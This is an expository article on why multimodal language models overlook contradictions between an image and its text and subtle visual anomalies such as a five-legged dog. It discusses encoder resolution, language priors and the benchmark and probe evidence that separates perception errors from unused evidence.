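# Why multimodal language models miss contradictions between image and text, and subtle visual anomalies

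## How a model reads an image and text together

A multimodal language model takes text and images, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs, check documents and operate software from screenshots. When a question contradicts the picture, or the picture contains something odd that the question does not mention, the models often answer as if nothing were wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a product page whose title advertises a MAC lipstick while the specification table lists the brand as "Petansy". A model that answers a shopper's question from the title alone passes the error on to the shopper.

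A miss like this can arise at several points between the pixels and the answer, and the remedy depends on the point.

### From pixels to answer

Most current models have three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) outlines. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A projector, usually a small network, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the results are called visual tokens. The language model then processes the visual tokens and pieces of the user's text as one long sequence.

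*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that designs have gradually converged on joining a vision encoder and a language model that were already trained separately. The language model has therefore learned a great deal from text, including how many legs a dog has, before it processes its first picture.

Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, appears in much of the research on these faults. Its projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The model also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model also receives less processed detail. The number of visual tokens still limits how fine that detail can be. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran some of the tests in *See, Think, Use* on Qwen3-VL with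 at most 256 visual tokens per image. At that limit, a square photo becomes a 16-by-16 grid, and a leg one twentieth as wide as the photo is narrower than one column.

The language model processes every token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector for that token, called the hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets each hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next text token, adds one to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure has no separate step that compares the text with the image. For the answer to mention a mismatch, the words that mention it must be more probable than the words of an ordinary answer.

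*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current models the visual tokens come before the question. A token can draw only on what precedes it, so the hidden states of the visual tokens carry information from the image alone. The question can affect only what later tokens take from those states.

### Why training favours agreement

Developers train the parts to work together using pictures paired with matching text. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of image-caption pairs, visual knowledge collections and text-recognition data, and then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. The team also filtered out badly matched material and used a model to expand thin captions. Filtering helps keep the model from learning the wrong words for things, but it also leaves the training data with few texts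 that contradict their pictures.

Nearly every dog described in captions has four legs, so a model can often predict the right word without relying much on the image. Researchers call this kind of expectation, formed from text and typical cases, a language prior.

Developers next train the model on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards responses that earn a high score. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists adherence to the user's explicit directives among the scoring criteria for general use, along with helpfulness, factual accuracy and style for open-ended requests. Earlier, when assembling the instruction data, the team had discarded requests whose answers it could not readily verify and reworded ambiguous ones. Such training includes many sound tasks but probably far fewer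 examples of objecting to faulty ones. Yan and colleagues similarly complain that developers across the field mostly train and test their models as if image and instruction always fitted together.

Specialised training may strengthen this habit. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Describe, Don't Ask*, examine methods that teach a model fine detail through questions about small regions of an image. Every question assumes its target is present (asking for the colour of a bicycle assumes a bicycle), and they argue that this makes the model prone to give a definite answer even when the target is absent. Their evidence is an analysis of cases, not a measured rate, so their claim is best read as a plausible mechanism.

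Some training methods push in the other direction. The Qwen team also used reinforcement learning to correct strong but wrong expectations, with tasks such as counting objects that appear in counter-intuitive numbers. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) describes a way to create examples that ordinary data lacks. One model extracts something true about an image, and another replaces it with something false and writes a question that assumes the false version. The training answer points out the error.

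### Contradictions and anomalies

A cross-modal contradiction is a conflict between what the text states or presupposes and what the image shows. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) sorts these conflicts by whether the text is wrong about an object, an attribute or a relation. For example, a question might ask about a cat when there is no cat, a red car when the car is blue, or a cup to the left of a laptop when the cup is on the right. A question that presupposes something untrue has a false premise. The conflicting text can also be a passage supplied with the question, as in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026).

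Test sets do not always follow this definition. Yan and colleagues collect four kinds of hidden fault: missing objects, ambiguous references, contradictory facts and goals that the scene makes impossible. A missing object is a plain cross-modal contradiction, but an ambiguous reference could simply mean several things, none of which conflicts with the image. In the lipstick case, both conflicting statements are in the image. An overall score on such a set therefore combines rather different abilities.

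A subtle visual anomaly is a small or local fault in the image itself that the question does not point out. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly as something that disrupts an established pattern or expectation, rather than something merely rare, so a dog of an unusual breed does not count. Not all anomalies are subtle. In *CAVE*'s collection of real photographs and screenshots, the median anomaly takes up 16% of the image.

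Studies use "anomaly" and its near-synonyms for at least four things, and what differs between them is the standard against which something is wrong.

- **An odd item among like items.** Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OddGridBench*, generate grids of identical icons, five to nine rows and columns, in which one icon differs slightly in colour, size, rotation or position. A typical size change is 5% to 15%. The standard is the neighbouring icons, and no knowledge of the world comes into it.
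- **Implausible content.** VIA-Bench, the test set of *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), includes hands and feet with extra or missing fingers and toes. Here the standard is common knowledge, so the language prior pulls directly against the picture.
- **A damaged region.** In *MMR-AD* (2026) the model receives an image of a normal object, a pill for instance, and has to say whether a second image shows a defect.
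- **A difference between two images.** *VDiff-Bench* (2026) poses the spot-the-difference puzzle of children's books in 1,756 questions. Neither image need have anything wrong with it. A group of models wrongly chose "no difference" on 51.3% to 80.9% of the questions about low-level changes.

A model might fail on the icon grids because it lacks fine visual detail, and on a six-fingered hand because its prior for five fingers is so strong. Both failures could be labeled poor anomaly detection.

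Training a model to catch contradictions between image and text may not teach it to catch faulty images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples from a data set built for rejecting false premises about valid images did not make it better at declining valid questions about invalid images. This result comes from a single training run, and the data set came with a different model.

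### The five-legged dog

Suppose a photo shows a dog with five legs, one of them off the ground, and a user asks, "Which of the dog's four legs is raised?" The fifth leg is a visual anomaly of the implausible kind, and the question contradicts the image by assuming that the dog has four legs. A good reply would name the raised leg and mention that the dog has five. If the model replies only "The front left leg," it may have identified the raised leg correctly, but it has not pointed out the false premise. This omission could have arisen at any of three points.

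When an image shows a dog with five legs, the encoder may miss the fifth. The leg may be too thin for the grid of patches to capture, or the encoder may blend it with the leg beside it. The visual tokens then represent an ordinary dog, and later parts of the model can't recover the missing leg. A wrong answer from this cause is a perception error.

In a **utilisation failure**, the visual tokens carry evidence of a fifth leg, but the answer follows the language prior of four. Ding and colleagues report a similar real case, using a picture of a pig edited to change its number of legs. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B to draw a box around every leg, the boxes matched the edit, but when they asked how many legs the pig had, the answer did not. Across all counting questions on edited images, with the 256-token limit, the model drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of questions and gave the right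 number in 4.2% of its answers. The gap suggests that some of the evidence was available but unused. However, the boxes were wrong on most of the questions, so perception was also a large part of the problem.

**The model registers the fault and names a leg anyway.** In this case, called forced compliance, the model's internal states or its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer) reflects that something is wrong with the picture or the question, but the final answer doesn't say so. A trace of the leg in the vectors is not enough to count as registering the fault.

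"Forced" here refers to the influence of a trained habit of doing what the instruction asks. It does not imply that anyone is coercing the model, or that the model intends to deceive or please anyone. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, give a similar caution about their term "visual sycophancy", which they use for models that register a blank image and still answer a question about it. Their experiments involve no user pressure. They also found that the habit varies greatly between models. On blank images, the Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. A blank image is a far cruder fault than an extra leg, so these rates do not carry over to the dog, but such large variation makes it unlikely that compliance is built into the architecture.

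Veikherman and colleagues divide errors slightly differently, into two kinds, according to whether the model encoded the needed evidence. Forced compliance would be a utilisation failure in their scheme. They stress that the final answer alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. Likewise, in the dog example, the user gets "The front left leg" in all three cases.

### Implicit tests, explicit tests and probes

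To tell the causes apart, researchers vary the question or look inside the model. In an implicit test, they give the model the faulty task without comment, as with the question about the dog's four legs, and check whether the reply mentions the fault. In an explicit test, they ask whether something is wrong, with a question such as "Is there anything unusual about this dog?" Yan and colleagues ran both tests on the same images. For a missing object, they gave the model only the instruction in the implicit test, and in the explicit test they asked whether the object the instruction referred to was in the scene. If a model passes the explicit test but fails the implicit one, it can evidently find the fault when prompted, so a perception error is less likely.

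A yes-or-no question gives only limited evidence, because a model can answer correctly just by favoring one answer. In the first version of the test set, every item contains a fault, so the correct answer is "no" for every missing object and "yes" for every contradiction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions, roughly what a model would score if it tended to say "no" regardless of the picture. An explicit test should also include images and questions with no faults, so that it measures false alarms (objections to inputs with nothing wrong).

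Some studies use a wording between the two. In *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which is not the similarly titled VIA-Bench paper, question writers ask directly about the anomalous element in neutral terms and may not use phrases such as "what is unusual about". For the dog, the question would be "How many legs does this dog have?", with four among the wrong options. A correct answer shows that the evidence reached the output, but not that the model would have mentioned it without being asked.

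Researchers usually look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one particular fact from the model's hidden states. For example, they might train a probe on the hidden states for photos of four-legged and five-legged animals. If it then sorts new photos correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups. However, a probe can succeed by using an incidental cue, or miss evidence that is there. Even a sound result does not show that the model uses the information when it answers.

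## How small visual details are lost

A multimodal language model can flag an extra finger or leg only if some trace of it reaches the model's visual tokens. Software resizes the image, and the encoder and projector then turn it into a limited number of these tokens. Small details can be lost at each step. The encoder's training also affects which details the tokens represent.

### Following a finger through the encoder

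Suppose someone uploads a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel photo of a person with a raised hand. The hand has six fingers, each 12 pixels wide, with 4-pixel gaps between them.

The photo may shrink before the encoder processes it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes an encoder that accepts images of varying resolution, so this photo could keep its full size. But anyone running the model can cap the number of visual tokens to save computing time, and the software then shrinks the photo to fit. Under the 256-token cap that Ding and colleagues used, the photo would shrink to 512 pixels on each side, each finger to 6 pixels and each gap to 2. A larger photo, such as a phone picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, would lose more. It would shrink to about 15% of its original width, so a finger 60 pixels wide would end up about 9 pixels wide. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and no later step can separate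 them again.

At full size, the encoder divides the photo into 4,096 patches, in 64 rows of 64, each 16 by 16 pixels. A finger is narrower than a patch, but the patch borders fall at fixed intervals whatever the picture shows, so one finger may lie inside a single column of patches while its neighbour straddles two.

After the two-by-two merging, each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the photo becomes a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. A finger fills 38% of a token's width. Two fingers and the gap between them take up 28 pixels, so both can fall inside the same token. Five fingers in a row would span 76 pixels and six would span 92, so the sixth finger widens the hand by only 16 pixels, or half a token.

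Each token in the predecessor model covered a slightly smaller area of the image. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, also in groups of four, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels.

| Setting | Photo after resizing | Visual tokens | Finger's share of a token's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, full size | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 1,024 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL, capped at 256 tokens | 512 × 512 pixels | 256 | 19% |
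| Qwen2.5-VL, close to full size | about 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | about 1,340 | 43% |

A token is a long list of numbers that can in principle represent two fingers side by side, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that the sixth finger is lost. But the model can't count fingers by counting tokens. It depends on the encoder and projector to put the right information into each token. The Qwen team reports much better fine-grained perception in Qwen3-VL than in Qwen2.5-VL, even though each Qwen3-VL token covers about 30% more of the picture, so token size can't fully explain why details are lost.

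Qwen3-VL adds vectors from three depths of its encoder, a design adapted from an earlier method called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these vectors don't raise the resolution, because they use the same grid and the same number of tokens as the main ones. They therefore can't restore anything that resizing removed. The original DeepStack did add resolution, by combining an overall view of 336 by 336 pixels with crops from a version of the image twice as wide and twice as high.

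### What captions teach an encoder

Many vision encoders were first trained with CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training). CLIP computes one vector for each image in a batch and one for each caption. It then adjusts the encoder so that each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to the other captions' vectors.

Suppose the caption of the raised-hand photo is "a man waving on a beach". If no other caption in the batch mentions a man on a beach, the model can find the right match from those two details alone. The number of fingers doesn't affect the score, so training does almost nothing to make the model represent it. The same is true of which way a dog is facing, or whether a butterfly's wings are open, unless captions in the batch differ on that point.

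Developers usually train the encoder further after it has learned to match images with captions. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises how this was done for Qwen2.5-VL. After CLIP-style training, the encoder was trained together with the projector and language model on questions about images. Qwen3-VL starts from a later encoder, SigLIP-2, whose predecessor SigLIP also learned by matching images with captions. Its joint training includes many tasks that depend on local detail, such as drawing boxes around objects, pointing at them and counting them. For diagrams alone, the team generated a million exercises in locating points, such as corners and intersections, and two million questions about visual detail. Such tasks can reward the model for capturing details that captions leave out. It is hard to say how much they helped, because the team changed the encoder, the data and the architecture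 at the same time.

### The image pairs of 2024

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that a caption-trained encoder can pass its weaknesses on to a multimodal model. The researchers looked for pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP represents almost identically. To find these pairs automatically, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, as a separate measure of how different two images look. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, where a value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

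A test called MMVP uses 150 of these pairs, with one simple question per image, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing between two options would score 25%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, scored 38.7%. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than chance. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. That figure appears to count single questions, not pairs, so the gap between the volunteers and the models may be slightly smaller than it looks, but it was still very large.

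The researchers then tested the encoders alone. They sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and checked whether ten CLIP-type encoders could match each image with a short description of it. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The multimodal models mostly did badly on the same patterns as CLIP. The correlation with CLIP's performance was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, two open models that use a CLIP encoder, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. A correlation across nine patterns is only rough evidence, and some patterns may be hard for any system. Still, it fits the idea that the encoder limited the open models.

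In one experiment, raising the resolution of the original LLaVA from 224 to 336 pixels increased its visual tokens from 256 to 576, but its MMVP score rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%. Interleaving tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 at the lower resolution raised the score to 16.7%. The researchers concluded that the kind of features mattered more than their number.

That conclusion is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it because they are all below chance. A model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair gets every pair wrong, while one that guesses at random gets a quarter of them right. Some of the rise to 16.7% could therefore come from more varied guessing. Adding DINOv2 tokens to LLaVA-1.5, which already scored 24.7%, raised its score less, to 28.0%. Blending the two sets of features before the projector, with three quarters from DINOv2, raised LLaVA's MMVP score to 18.7%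 but lowered its score for following instructions from 81.8 to 75.8.

The researchers built MMVP from image pairs that CLIP was bad at telling apart, so it doesn't estimate how often models misread ordinary pictures. CLIP's similarity score compares one summary vector per image, but a model like LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. Those patch vectors may still differ when the score is high, so a high score doesn't mean that all the information is lost.

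### How small is too small?

MMVP tests whether an encoder can tell two pictures apart, but not how large a detail has to be to be detected. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*. They generated 428,000 images in which a target moved, shrank, rotated or appeared against a different background, and tested 21 models on them. In the two basic tasks, the model had to name an object from 90 classes or say which of eight directions an arrow pointed.

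Fan and colleagues focused their closer analysis on LLaVA because its code, training data and parameters are open. The model's accuracy dropped sharply as the target shrank, then levelled off at its minimum when the target covered about one hundredth of the image, or a tenth of the width and a tenth of the height. They call this a visual acuity threshold, by analogy with human eyesight. In the 1,024-pixel photo, a tenth of the width is 102 pixels, so the entire six-fingered hand, at 92 pixels across, would be below the threshold.

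There is no good reason to apply this threshold to newer models that process more tokens. It is interesting mainly because it is so high. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, so an object at the threshold spans more than two tokens in each direction. If the model fails on objects of that size, something other than token width must be contributing.

All seven models in the study also did better on both tasks in the regions surrounding the centre of the image than in the centre itself, although earlier work on vision networks had suggested that they should process the centre best. For arrows, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 11B rose from 27.2% in the centre to 35.9% around it, and that of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 15.3% to 18.0%. For objects, the differences were often negligible. LLaVA-1.6, for example, went from 1.94% to 1.95%, which means it hardly recognised objects in either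 region, since random guessing among 90 classes would score about 1.1%.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. In the main results, LLaVA-1.5 named the arrow's direction correctly 39.9% of the time when its position varied, which can't be an average of 15.3% and 18.0%. Perhaps the two analyses used different images. Either way, the evidence that these models have an edge bias is stronger than the evidence for its size.

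Fan and colleagues also tried to find where the detail is lost. They trained linear probes on the vectors just before and just after the projector, and compared how well each probe identified the object or the arrow's direction. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on arrows fell from 82.6% before the projector to 11.7% after it, and accuracy on objects fell from 44.2% to 3.2%. For Qwen2-VL, accuracy on arrows was 100% at both points, and accuracy on objects rose from 44.6% to 65.9%.

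They interpret the drop in LLaVA as an irrecoverable loss of information. But a projector can't add information about an image that wasn't in the encoder's output, so the rise in Qwen2-VL must mean that the projector rearranged the information into a form that a simple classifier could use. The drop in LLaVA may likewise mean only that the information became harder to read. The language model is far more complex than a linear probe and might still extract some of it. The probes do show that models differ a great deal at this step, and that a detail can survive the encoder and still reach the language model in a less usable form.

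### Finding the odd one out

Arrows and single objects make tests easy to control, but an anomaly usually differs from the things around it. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect such differences, using a dataset called SalBench. It contains 2,514 computer-generated seven-by-seven grids, each with one item that differs in colour, orientation or size, and 2,001 photographs of several similar objects with one that stands out. These differences should be obvious at a glance, unlike the slight ones in Weng and colleagues' icon grids.

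The model has to name the features in which the odd item differs, but doesn't have to point to the item. It chooses from three options for the grids and seven for the photographs (orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern). More than one can be right. The main results use an F1 score, which penalises both missing features and wrongly added ones.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored 89.2 on the grids and 47.6 on the photographs. The paper's abstract describes the 47.6% as accuracy on a simple task but omits the higher score on the grids. Other large models showed a similar gap. Claude Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 88.8 and 41.6. Smaller models scored lower even on the grids, where Qwen2-VL-7B scored 55.7.

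Difficulty finding the odd object is probably not the main reason the large models did worse on real scenes than at picking out a large circle among small ones. In a variation on the test, Dahou and colleagues also gave the models the odd object's coordinates. GPT-4o's score on the photographs stayed almost the same, at 47.3. When a red box marked the object in the image, the score fell to 42.6. If finding the object had been the main difficulty, the coordinates should have helped, unless the model couldn't use them.

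The labels may be part of the problem. Almost half of the objects in the photographs differ in colour and in something else. Someone who notices the one striped mug on a shelf might still disagree with the answer key about whether it differs in colour, in pattern or in both. The main comparison lists scores only for models, so it doesn't show how well people would name the features, as opposed to spotting the object. SalBench is evidence of weak performance on a task that includes perception, but it doesn't isolate whether the models perceive the odd object.

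### A newer test with human checks

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) took more care in *HumanSightBench* to establish that people can do the tasks. The test has 2,876 short questions on tasks such as counting, tracing lines, reading text and recognising mirror images. Each question had to be clear, have a single correct answer, depend on the image alone and be hard to guess from the text. Three adults also had to answer it correctly, independently and within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the image but not edit it. Because correct human answers were a condition of selection, there is no average human score to compare with the models.

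Each model had three attempts at every question and got credit if at least one was correct. This measure, called pass@3, is generous because a model that gets a question right once scores the same as one that gets it right every time. The table shows the percentages for four of the eight models and some of the 21 abilities.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Qwen3-VL-235B |
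|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid recognition | 81 | 54.3 | 92.6 | 63.0 | 14.8 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 39.1 |
| Character recognition | 484 | 19.6 | 53.9 | 66.9 | 47.1 |
| Text content | 137 | 16.8 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 27.7 |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 32.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 65.6%, but even with three attempts it failed on about a third of questions that three people had answered correctly. Counting was the weakest ability on average, and the best counting score was Astra's 27.5%.

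Su and colleagues also studied questions on which four leading models, including Astra, all failed. They describe four patterns, with one example of each.

- In *prior substitution*, the model gives what one would expect to see. A speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", and all four models read "Grito" (Spanish for "shout") in all three attempts.
- In *pseudo-measurement*, the model produces a precise-looking count that doesn't match the picture. Asked how many rings had the same colour as a marked one, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. The correct answer was 106.
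- In *gestalt integration failure*, the model picks up local features but misses the whole. The models variously found a cat, a tiger or a fox in a pattern of zigzag stripes that formed a panda.
- In *orientation collapse*, the model replaces an in-between orientation with a standard one. A cartoon fox had its head facing the viewer and its eyes turned to the left, and all four models answered that it was looking at the viewer.

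The researchers warn that these cases do not show how common each pattern is or what causes it. The causes may well differ. The fox's pupils may be only a few pixels wide, so the encoder could have lost them. The panda fills a large part of the picture, so token size is unlikely to be the cause. The misread "cirto" might come from the encoder or from a language prior overriding letters that the encoder represented correctly.

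After the human checks, the team removed questions that models already answered well. This makes the test more useful for comparing strong models, but readers can infer little from a score of 65.6% about how often a model errs in everyday use. The choice of questions can greatly change a model's score. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 8.4% on counting here, while the Qwen team reports 93.7% on CountBench, an older counting test.

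Su and colleagues don't name the models they used for this screening. If they used GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra, for example, the selection would have favoured Astra. They also resized the images for some models and not for others, so the comparison between models is partly a comparison between input settings. At least one question also seems to conflict with the rules for human reviewers, since most people wouldn't find it easy to count 106 rings within 60 seconds.

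### What has improved since 2024

Models have become much better at many tests of fine detail. The Qwen team reported in late 2025 that its largest Qwen3-VL model scored 85.9% on V\*, which asks about small objects in large photos, and 79.5% on VlmsAreBlind, a set of simple geometric puzzles. Tools that let the model work on parts of an image, such as by zooming in, can raise such scores further. On HumanSightBench, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising grids and tracing lines, although the line-tracing result is based on only 25 questions.

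Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of their own test data and found that it still traced paths badly. They concluded that the architecture was at fault, not the training data. The new line-tracing results don't refute this, because they come from a different test and OpenAI may have changed the architecture. But they do suggest that whatever held back the earlier models can be overcome.

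Models have improved much more slowly at counting many items, and they still struggle with small details in large images. The same Qwen3-VL model scored 84.3% on a test with 4K images and 76.6% on the version with 8K images. Models are also still unreliable at reading exactly what is written rather than what one would expect. All three weaknesses matter for anomalies, because noticing an extra finger or a wrong letter on a label requires reading a small part of the picture exactly.

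Progress is hard to quantify because no single test covers the whole period with comparable models and settings. GPT-4V's 38.7% on MMVP and Astra's 65.6% on HumanSightBench can't be compared directly. The questions are different, and MMVP requires two correct answers per pair, while HumanSightBench accepts one correct answer in three attempts.

### Why a low score doesn't convict the encoder

Two sets of results show how misleading it would be to blame the encoder for every wrong answer.

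In the Qwen team's comparison, GPT-5 scored 53.4% on VlmsAreBlind with minimal reasoning and 80.5% with high reasoning. On V\*, it scored 56.7% and 72.8%. Reasoning happens after the image is encoded, so it can't add missing details to the visual tokens. Unless OpenAI processes images differently at the two settings, which outsiders can't check, the tokens must have contained enough information to answer many of the questions that the model got wrong with minimal reasoning.

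The other example comes from Fan and colleagues' probes. A linear probe on the output of Qwen2-VL's projector identified the direction of every arrow correctly. Yet when the researchers varied the arrow's position and asked Qwen2-VL-7B which way it pointed, only 40.2% of the answers were right. The probe had the advantage of being trained on this task, and the two figures may not come from identical images. Even so, a gap this large points to a utilisation failure.

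The model may also answer wrongly because it misunderstood the question, or be marked wrong because it described the right feature with a word that isn't in the answer key. HumanSightBench uses another language model to mark the answers, and that model can make mistakes too. Even a correct answer may not have come from the right part of the image. Su and colleagues show a case in which a model gave the right number for a question about a table but pointed to the wrong place in the image as its evidence.

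A low score is much stronger evidence of a perception error when other evidence supports the same diagnosis. The problem is probably in the encoding if the detail is smaller than a patch after resizing, probes can't find it in the visual tokens, and the model answers correctly once the detail is larger. If the detail is large and the answer is still wrong, the language prior is a more likely cause, especially in pictures of things that rarely occur.

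## Pictures that contradict what the model expects

A multimodal language model may miscount the legs in a photo of a five-legged dog because its encoder loses the extra leg. Even if the encoder keeps it, almost everything the model has learned about dogs favours the answer "four". Several research teams have used edited or unusual pictures to measure how much this expectation, called the language prior, affects the answer.

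### How an expectation competes with a picture

When a user asks how many legs the dog in a picture has, the probabilities the model gives "four" and "five" depend on both the picture and what it learned about dogs and legs in training. Researchers can roughly measure the influence of training, called the prior, by asking the same question without the picture. They then add the picture and see how far the probabilities move.

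Suppose that without the picture, the model rates "four" 99 times as probable as "five". If the photo makes "five" 20 times more probable relative to "four", the odds of "five" against "four" become 20 to 99, and "four" still has a probability of about 83%. A clearer photo that multiplied the odds by 200 would give "five" a probability of about 67%. The network need not multiply odds this way, but this invented example shows how a picture can greatly change a model's probabilities without changing its answer.

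They also show why perception errors and utilisation failures can be hard to separate. If the encoder captures the fifth leg only faintly, the photo might multiply the odds by 3 instead of 200. That could be enough when the model has no firm expectation, as with the number of buttons on a shirt, but it is far too little to overcome a strong prior that dogs have four legs.

The wording of the question matters too. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strength of the prior from "cross-modal coverage", which is how much of the picture the words already describe. For instance, a question that mentions a dog already describes much of a photo of a dog.

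### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this competition with familiar things that have a well-known number of parts. They usually changed that number by one, so an Adidas logo had four stripes and a chessboard had an extra row. For pictures of animals, they had an image generator draw side views and then add a leg. They kept one clear picture per species, leaving 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. The full set has 464 pictures of seven kinds, each in three sizes.

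The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They contained no false statements that could also have caused errors.

The team mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly, but on the test pictures they were right only 17% of the time on average. In 76% of cases, they gave the answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding pattern. Vo and colleagues call this share the bias rate.

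| Subject | What the researchers changed | Correct (%) | Predicted wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | Number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

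The seventh kind, optical illusions, raises the overall average accuracy, which is about 11% without it. The questions are yes-or-no, and half of the pictures are unaltered classic illusions. The models were right on 78% of the classic versions and 24% of the altered ones.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures confirms that the models recognise the animals and logos and know the usual numbers, but not that they can count the parts. A model that ignored the dog's legs would still answer "four" correctly.

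The bias rate is better evidence. Nearly all the wrong answers about animals were the usual number. If the models had simply miscounted, their answers for the five-legged dog should have included three, six and seven. But the bias rate can't show where the error arose, because a model that never encoded the fifth leg would also answer "four".

Poor perception probably causes some of the errors. The models were right on 17.6% of the altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of the car logos, and Vo and colleagues point out that a car's emblem takes up much less of the picture. However, tripling the width and height of the images raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

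Other models could find many of the extra legs. Moondream-2B, a small model that can list the coordinates of each item, got 74% of the animal questions right when the researchers counted the coordinates it listed. Molmo-72B, which can also point to items before counting them, scored 90% on the animal questions where it pointed first. These results show that the pictures are clear enough for a model to count from. But the models were trained differently from GPT-4.1, so their success doesn't prove that GPT-4.1's encoder captured the legs.

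People also had little trouble when they had enough time to look. In an online study of the animal pictures, 78 participants saw each image for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Those who had 2 seconds counted the legs correctly in 94% of the altered pictures. At 0.2 seconds, accuracy fell to 50%, and 34% of the answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People, too, therefore fall back on what they expect when they have too little time.

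To find out where the models' errors came from, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. A probe on the encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, and a probe on the language model's last layer did so with 89% accuracy. The model's answers were right only half the time, because it answered "four" for almost every animal.

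This looks like a utilisation failure, but the image generator had drawn the fifth leg in a separate step. If the four-legged pictures were not edited in a similar way, the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of editing. The language model in this test also had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the five main models.

The researchers then tested whether familiar surroundings make the usual answer more likely. When they removed or changed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%. They conclude that the background prompts the expected answer. But other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the expected answers that were lost, so the prior can't be the models' only problem.

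A model's expectations may come from the image itself as well as from training. Vo and colleagues tested models on grids they had invented, in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell. When the models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern.

Later models did somewhat better. GPT-5 averaged 31% on the whole test and 85% on the chess pieces, but only 5% on the animals.

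### What prompting changed

Vo and colleagues tried several prompts to make the models examine the pictures more carefully. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7 points. For the animal pictures, telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

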